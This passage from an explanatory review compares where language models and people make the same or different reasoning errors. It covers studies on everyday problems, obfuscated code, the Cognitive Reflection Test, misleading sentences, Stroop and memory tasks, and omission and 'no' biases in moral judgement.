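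When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a student with weak knowledge of the subject, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. An exam board therefore could not learn where weaker students struggle just by asking a strong model to imitate one.

To find out whether models share errors that people don't make, we need to compare their actual answers. Shared errors would suggest a common cause, such as overlapping training text. Tuck and Verma found an average correlation of 0.457 between pairs of models, slightly higher than the best correlation between a model and people. However, they compared models with each other on whole-puzzle scores, and models with people on individual words. A puzzle has about 47 words, so chance successes and failures partly cancel out in its total score, which tends to raise the correlation. The two figures therefore don't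 show that models agree with each other more than with people.

### Mistakes that models share with people

On everyday problems, models often fail where people do. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short problems and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. In one problem, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but people often got this wrong. People averaged 71% overall.

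For the 42 models whose parameters are public, the researchers measured confidence as the difference between a model's scores for the correct and incorrect options. They divided the problems into 22 groups by topic and by which part of the story the solver had to fill in. Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its confidence and human accuracy across these groups.

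The agreement was weaker within groups of problems of the same kind. Within these groups, when a model's confidence was one standard deviation higher, human accuracy was about 2.7 percentage points higher on average across the models, and about 9 points higher for Gemma 4 12B. In 15 of the 22 groups, Gemma predicted an individual's answers about as well as the average of the other participants did.

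Details that should not matter affected both people and models. When the problem was about coffee on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but when it was about stew, fewer than 1% did. People may have assumed the story mentioned the stove because someone was cooking the stew, so, as with the unusually small apricots, the intended answer may not be the only sensible one. The models' responses shifted in similar ways, so they may have learned the same assumptions from text that people wrote.

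People's errors were also fairly consistent. Studdiford and Lupyan asked people in a second group to retry the questions they had got wrong, and they tended to repeat their mistakes. Random guessing or lapses of attention would not produce this pattern.

The researchers also looked for the source of these errors in the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant details, such as whether a problem mentioned a painting or a mountain, and others to relevant ones, such as whether it said north or south. Switching off the first kind made the models' responses much less similar to people's, while switching off the second kind had less effect. The models' resemblance to people therefore seems to depend on associations with particular objects. The experiment can't show whether people's errors arise in the same way.

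More accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, because they avoided many of the common mistakes. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on problems that people found hard. As with o1 on the cipher, differences in difficulty were easier to see in the number of tokens than in accuracy.

In a study of computer code, only the reasoning models resembled people. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which 50 students predicted the output of short programs. Each of the 20 programs had an original form and four obfuscated forms, which did the same thing but were harder to read. Some obfuscated forms had meaningless or misleading names, and others had their steps rearranged confusingly.

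The researchers gave the same 100 items to seven small models. The correlations with human accuracy were:

| Model | Trained to reason | Accuracy, lowest to highest form | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Yes | 3–6% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 52–64% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 33–45% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 5–6% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | No | 9–13% | 0.10 |
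| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 12–23% | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama 7B | No | 10–13% | 0.02 |

The last three correlations could easily be due to chance. When Le and colleagues divided the students by programming experience, the reasoning models' average correlation with each group was between 0.24 and 0.30.

The highest correlation comes from Phi-4 Mini, which was almost always wrong. Its ranking depends on the few programs it sometimes got right, and their answers may simply have been easy to guess. The results for SmolLM3 and the DeepSeek model are more informative because their scores were not close to the floor. The three models without reasoning training also had low scores, so their results are less informative about which programs were hard for them.

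Misleading names appeared to affect experienced programmers and models differently. The programmers' accuracy rose from 40% (17 of 42 answers correct) to 56% (15 of 27), while the DeepSeek model's fell from 64% to 52%. The programmers' increase could easily be chance because there were so few answers.

The two studies may have reached different results for reasoning models because people approach the two tasks differently. To predict a program's output, a person usually has to follow it line by line, and a model that writes out its steps does much the same. On an everyday problem, a person may answer from a quick impression that a reasoning model would go on to correct. Neither study tested this explanation, and the reasoning models in the code study were also far smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2.

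### How much could be noise

Random variation in human scores makes people and models look less similar than they are. The studies differ greatly in how many people answered each question:

| Task | Human answers per question | Standard error if half of people are right |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling Bee words | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| Medical exam questions | Over 300 | Under 3 points |
| Everyday problems | About 18 | About 12 points |
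| Obfuscated programs | About 6 | About 20 points |
| Dutch word puzzles | 3 | About 29 points |

The figure for programs comes from the published percentages, which imply about 600 answers in total.

A standard formula shows how noise affects a correlation:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of human scores × reliability of model scores)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If reliability were 0.5 for people and 0.9 for a model, perfect agreement between them would appear as a correlation of about 0.67. The true correlations for the code and the Dutch puzzles could therefore be much higher than the observed ones.

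The Spelling Bee and the medical exam showed weaker agreement than the everyday problems. Noise in the human data can't explain this, because the human scores for those two tests are much more precise, so the model scores are a more likely cause. Most of the medical questions were too easy for the models' scores to show which were harder. In the Spelling Bee, a model using one setting either finds a word or misses it, so many words are tied. GPT-5-mini found 68% of the words at its best, and at that rate ties alone would limit the correlation to about 0.8. The observed correlation was 0.41, about half of that, so the difference between GPT-5-mini and people is probably real.

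Studdiford and Lupyan avoided much of this problem by measuring confidence, which varies even among questions that a model gets right. Their stronger results may be partly due to this choice.

### Whether common text explains the difference

Even a precise correlation between people and models would not show whether training text causes the models' errors. To test that, researchers would need to check whether models do better on questions with more common answers when people find the questions equally hard. None of these studies reports such a test, and only two examined how common the text was.

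Studdiford and Lupyan measured how ordinary each problem's wording was in two ways, by the average frequency of its three-word sequences and by its probability according to GPT-2. Including these measures in the analysis only reduced the relationship between model confidence and human accuracy from 2.7 points to 2.6. The models therefore agree with people for some reason beyond how ordinary the wording is.

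These measures mostly capture input probability, which McCoy and colleagues expected to matter less than output probability. They don't capture, for example, how often "warmer" follows a sentence about a stove. A model's confidence also comes from what it learned about text, so training text could still explain the agreement.

In the Dutch study, van Noord and Voors counted how often each answer appeared in a large collection of Dutch news, a measure closer to output probability. This frequency correlated with average model accuracy at 0.45 and with human success at 0.34. People also do better when the answer is a common word, so an effect of output probability on this task is not in itself a non-human pattern.

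The slightly higher figure for models doesn't show that they depend more on frequency than people do. Human success on each puzzle is estimated from only three answers, and the resulting noise would lower the correlation for people. The news collection may also differ from the models' training data.

The correlation also depends on the choice of questions. Items within a set of exam questions or word puzzles vary in many ways that could affect both people and models, such as how much knowledge they require. This variation can produce a positive correlation even if models also have weaknesses that people don't. The cipher sentences all require the same rule and have similar lengths, so people may find them about equally hard. If so, the human ranking would be mostly noise, and a rank correlation would not be very informative.

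For the cipher, comparing the size of the effect would be more useful. GPT-4 scored 38 percentage points lower on shuffled sentences than on news sentences. If people decoded the same sentences and their scores dropped much less, that would show that GPT-4's sensitivity to output probability is unusual. Letting people use pen and paper would show what a careful person can do, but having them decode in their heads would be a closer match to GPT-4, which had to answer without writing down any steps.

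## Human reasoning biases that models keep, lose or exaggerate

When people share a reasoning bias, psychologists can predict which questions they will get wrong and which wrong answer they will give. Researchers have given language models many of the problems that reveal these biases. A model may avoid the human mistake, make it about as often as people do, or make it more often. It may also make mistakes that people don't.

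### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short problems with an answer that comes to mind easily but is wrong. In one version, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. It is tempting to subtract 40 from 200 and say that the rice cooker costs $160. But the food processor would then cost $200, and the two together $360. If the rice cooker costs x dollars, the correct calculation is:

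x + (x + 40) = 200, so 2x = 160 and x = 80

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave a range of models 150 problems like this and 50 questions based on a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. They classified each answer as correct, intuitive (the tempting mistake) or atypical (any other mistake).

A late version of GPT-3 gave the intuitive answer to 86.7% of the reflection problems and the correct one to 5.3%. GPT-4 solved 98.6% of them and never gave the intuitive answer. On the questions with false assumptions, intuitive answers fell from 72% for GPT-3 to 8% for GPT-4.

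This bias grew before it faded. GPT-2 and other early models mostly gave atypical answers because they could barely do arithmetic. Intuitive answers became common only in larger models such as LLaMA, which gave them 63% of the time, apparently because a model needs some skill to make the same mistake as humans.

GPT-3 had enough skill to avoid the error. When the researchers reduced the price problems to simple subtraction by removing the "more than" phrase, GPT-3 solved all of them. It also had the factual knowledge, such as that whales are mammals, to detect every false assumption.

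The original problems are famous, so a model might have memorised the answers. To prevent this, Hagendorff and Fabi used new versions written by research assistants who did not know the hypothesis. A model could still have learned from the originals how to solve this type of problem, and such familiarity can help a lot. In the same study, adding 45 solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy across all 200 questions from 10.5% to 77.5%, close to the 79.5% that ChatGPT scored without examples.

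Hagendorff and Fabi think it unlikely that OpenAI trained its newer models on these tests. They suggest training on step-by-step reasoning in general as a better explanation, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm it.

Researchers could check this by giving the newer models problems that only look tricky. If the food processor simply costs $40, the rice cooker really does cost $160. A model that had learned to expect a trick might answer $80, much as models often gave trick answers to altered riddles. Hagendorff and Fabi tested GPT-3 on such simplified problems, but such tests would be more informative for models that no longer make the original mistake.

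### Believable conclusions and misleading sentences

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, even when they are asked only whether it is logical. Compare these two arguments:

- All birds lay eggs. Penguins lay eggs. Therefore, penguins are birds.
- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore, penguins can fly.

The conclusion about eggs is true but does not follow from its premises, since crocodiles lay eggs too. The conclusion about flying is false but does follow from its premises. A person who judges each argument by whether they believe its conclusion would wrongly accept the one about eggs and wrongly reject the one about flying.

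Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models show human-like effects of this kind. We would expect this if models favor probable outputs, because "penguins can fly" is unlikely to be written. If familiar content causes the errors, removing it should help, and *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that replacing bias-inducing words with meaningless strings improves models' logical reasoning. Both papers predate most reasoning models, so they don't show how strong the effect is now.

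Misleading sentences allow a more direct comparison, because the same study tested people and models. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," readers tend to take the deer as what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "no" as correct.

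People were right only 37% of the time on these questions, compared with 95.4% on simple ones such as whether the deer ran into the woods. The researchers then varied the sentences in three ways:

- They put the clause about the deer first, which removes the misleading word order.
- They replaced the deer with a child, which people rarely hunt.
- They used verbs such as "wash", which make sense without an object because a boy can wash himself.

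Each change generally made the questions easier for people, and most models showed the same pattern. The most accurate model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. When models had to split each sentence into two simple ones, they again had more trouble with the misleading word order, so the errors don't depend on yes-or-no questions.

Some of these errors are debatable. The sentence about the man doesn't say what he hunted, so the strictly correct answer is "not necessarily", but a reader could reasonably guess that it was the deer. The error is clearer in the case of a boy who washed while the dog barked, because that sentence means he washed himself.

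People saw one word every half second and could not look back, while the models were given the whole sentence. People would probably do better if they could reread the sentence, so it is surprising that models make the same mistakes without the time pressure. Amouyal and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### The same effect with different errors

A model can score low on a psychology test without having a human bias. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that many of the wrong answers language models gave to classic reasoning problems were not the typical human ones. Researchers therefore need to look at the answers as well as the score.

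A model that shows the same effect as people may still make different errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychology experiments to text, gave them to 54 models with public parameters, and compared the results with published human data.

In one of these experiments, letters appear one at a time, and the task is to say whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance, like the second K in B, K, K. People and models both reported more false matches for lures than for ordinary letters. But the models reported a match for 32.8% of the ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7.1% for people. All the earlier letters stayed in the prompt, so forgetting can't explain this.

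In the Stroop test, people have to name the colour of a word while ignoring what it says, such as "red" in blue ink. The text version gives the colour as a label next to the word. The results were:

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answered with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |

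The conflict lowered accuracy by about 5 points for people and 37 for models, so models greatly exaggerate this human effect on average. For the nine largest models, the effect was only about 4 points larger than for people, a difference that could be due to chance. But these models still reported far more false matches than people did in the letter task, so larger models are not more like people in every respect.

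Nobody tested people on the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the change of format. The panel included many small models, the smallest with 0.36 billion parameters, but no commercial models such as GPT or Claude. Hou and colleagues did not check whether the training data included any of the published test materials.

A small study gives a clearer example of different errors adding up to a similar total. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated an experiment in which people read 24 sentences in an invented language and then judged whether 96 new ones followed its rules. People almost never accepted a sentence with the wrong word order, but had trouble learning which words belonged together.

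GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors than people overall, but its errors were of a different kind. It never accepted an incorrect sentence of any type, but it rejected about 40% of the correct ones. The reasoning model o3-mini rejected nearly everything. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five runs for each version of the language, but the difference in the type of error is large.

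### Moral choices and the word "no"

People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that this bias was stronger in four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) than in 285 people. Across 13 moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than the people to recommend doing nothing.

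The models also preferred the answer "no". 404 Media illustrates this with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The question can be worded as whether to leave the meeting and help, or as whether to stay rather than help. Answering "no" to both wordings means staying in the first case and helping in the second, although the situation is the same. Omission bias alone would not cause this, because a model that always preferred to stay would answer "no" to the first wording and "yes" to the second.

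People did not show this preference, and not every model did either. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports GPT-4o as an exception.

The two biases reappeared in further tests, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. One test used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and another used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models might have seen some of these dilemmas in training, but memorising a dilemma would not explain why the same model recommends opposite actions when the question changes.

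*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to format changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A preference for "no" could therefore be a preference for the word, for its position in the list of options, or for rejecting whatever the question proposes.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked about the same course of action using both "approve" and "oppose", and listed either "yes" or "no" first. The bias score runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes", with 0 for a model that answers consistently.

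Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. The published figures imply about −0.49 when "no" came first. The two effects are then:

- Word: (−0.91 + −0.49) / 2 = −0.70
- Position: (−0.91 − −0.49) / 2 = −0.21

This model's bias was mostly toward the word "no", and to a lesser extent toward whichever option came last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposal.

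GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Without reasoning, it scored −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions, which looks almost unbiased. But with neutral labels, it had a +0.42 preference for the option that agreed with the question, whether the question was about approving or opposing. An ordinary test that only reverses the question would have missed this preference.

The strong preference for "no" is therefore not a general feature of current models. But all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Huang tested had at least one measurable bias of this sort. Reasoning often changed the type of bias instead of removing it, although Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest setting.

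Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, which another model then classified. These decisions agreed closely with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions (median correlation 0.87). The models' judgments of the dilemmas thus seem fairly stable, though the yes-or-no format distorts them. Wording and order also affect people's survey answers, and Huang did not test people on these exact questions. Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas, so their study is better evidence that the preference for "no" is non-human.

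### Where a bias comes from

Language models can learn human biases from human text. If people often write a tempting but wrong answer to a problem, a model that predicts their text will learn that this answer is likely to follow the problem.

The prediction objective can also cause errors even when the training text contains no such mistakes. When GPT-4 decoded "monument" as "moment", it didn't need to have seen anyone make that mistake, because "moment" is the more common word. Hagendorff and Fabi give a similar explanation for why models tend to answer the question about whales as if whales had gills. People seldom answer a question by challenging it, so models have few examples of doing so.

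These two sources are hard to separate. A model might accept the argument about penguins and eggs because it learned from people's bad arguments, or because the conclusion is probable text. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without the bad arguments, and see whether the second model still had the bias, but none of these studies did this.

Later training is easier to study, because researchers can compare a model before and after it. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and only the chatbot version showed the omission bias and the preference for "no". The version trained only to predict text showed neither, nor did Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier, one of the authors, told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as its company and users wanted had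 caused the biases.

This is good evidence that the chatbot training matters, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. Developers usually train chatbots on both example answers and people's preferences between answers. The version without chatbot training might also follow questions less reliably, and if so, its answers could be too random to show a bias.

For misleading sentences, by contrast, Amouyal and colleagues found that instruction tuning had little effect on whether models and people found the same sentences hard. In one model, the similarity to people grew during next-word training. The errors on these sentences therefore probably come from learning to predict text, but the findings don't separate the influence of human text from that of the prediction objective.

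Later training can have opposite effects on different biases. Hou and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning strengthened some human-like biases in decisions. But if Hagendorff and Fabi are right about why GPT-4 solved the reflection problems, later training also removed a bias.

### Fewer human biases, other errors

A model can lack a human bias without reasoning better than people. GPT-4's results on the reflection problems suggest that it did reason better on those, because almost all its answers were correct. But on problems where something doubles in size every day, 38% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong in a way that differed from the typical human mistake.

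A model may also lack a bias because it can't do the task. In one of the memory tests in *CogBattery*, people study a list of words and later say which ones they saw. They often "remember" a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep" after studying "bed" and "dream". People made this mistake 46 percentage points more often with related words than with unrelated ones, and models only 16 points more often. When Hou and colleagues looked only at the 21 models that could reliably tell studied words from new ones, the difference between people and models fell from 29 points to about 6, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

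Removing one bias can also create the opposite one. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OMIT the Action* with 218 pairs of moral questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first question, you decide whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and you decide whether to stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no".

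Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model leaves things as they are whatever the outcome. They count two "yes" answers as action bias:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, reasoning before answering | 9.6% | 23.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
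| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5 if only omission bias is measured, although Claude's answers were more often consistent. Similarly, when Gemma reasoned before answering, it lost most of its omission bias, but much of that bias turned into action bias. Across the eight models in the main test, reasoning lowered average omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0% but raised average action bias from 6.2% to 14.3%, so about half of the apparent improvement was a shift to the opposite error.

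"No" always means not acting in these questions, so a model that is just more likely to output "no" would also appear to have omission bias. The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. On a random selection from the full set, the average omission bias was about 17%, compared with 30% on the selected dilemmas. Lee and colleagues did not test people.

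A human bias can also be useful. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people rely on mental shortcuts because they often work. The guess that the man hunted the deer, for example, would usually be right in ordinary conversation. A model that never made such guesses might score better on a test of misleading sentences but understand people less well.

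Finally, a test may cover only part of a decision. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and each of the others shows red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to say which button is different.

Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the one. If a player presses button A and it shows red, Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

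0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%

The best strategy is to keep pressing the most likely available button and name the most likely one at the end. It succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning, did about as well as people.

Guiomar and colleagues measured separately how much each player lost by pressing the wrong buttons and by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people. But all the models chose buttons less well than people did, though the difference was not significant for one of them. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. The reflection problems include all the information needed to solve them, so a model could solve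 them all and still be worse than people at deciding what information to look for.
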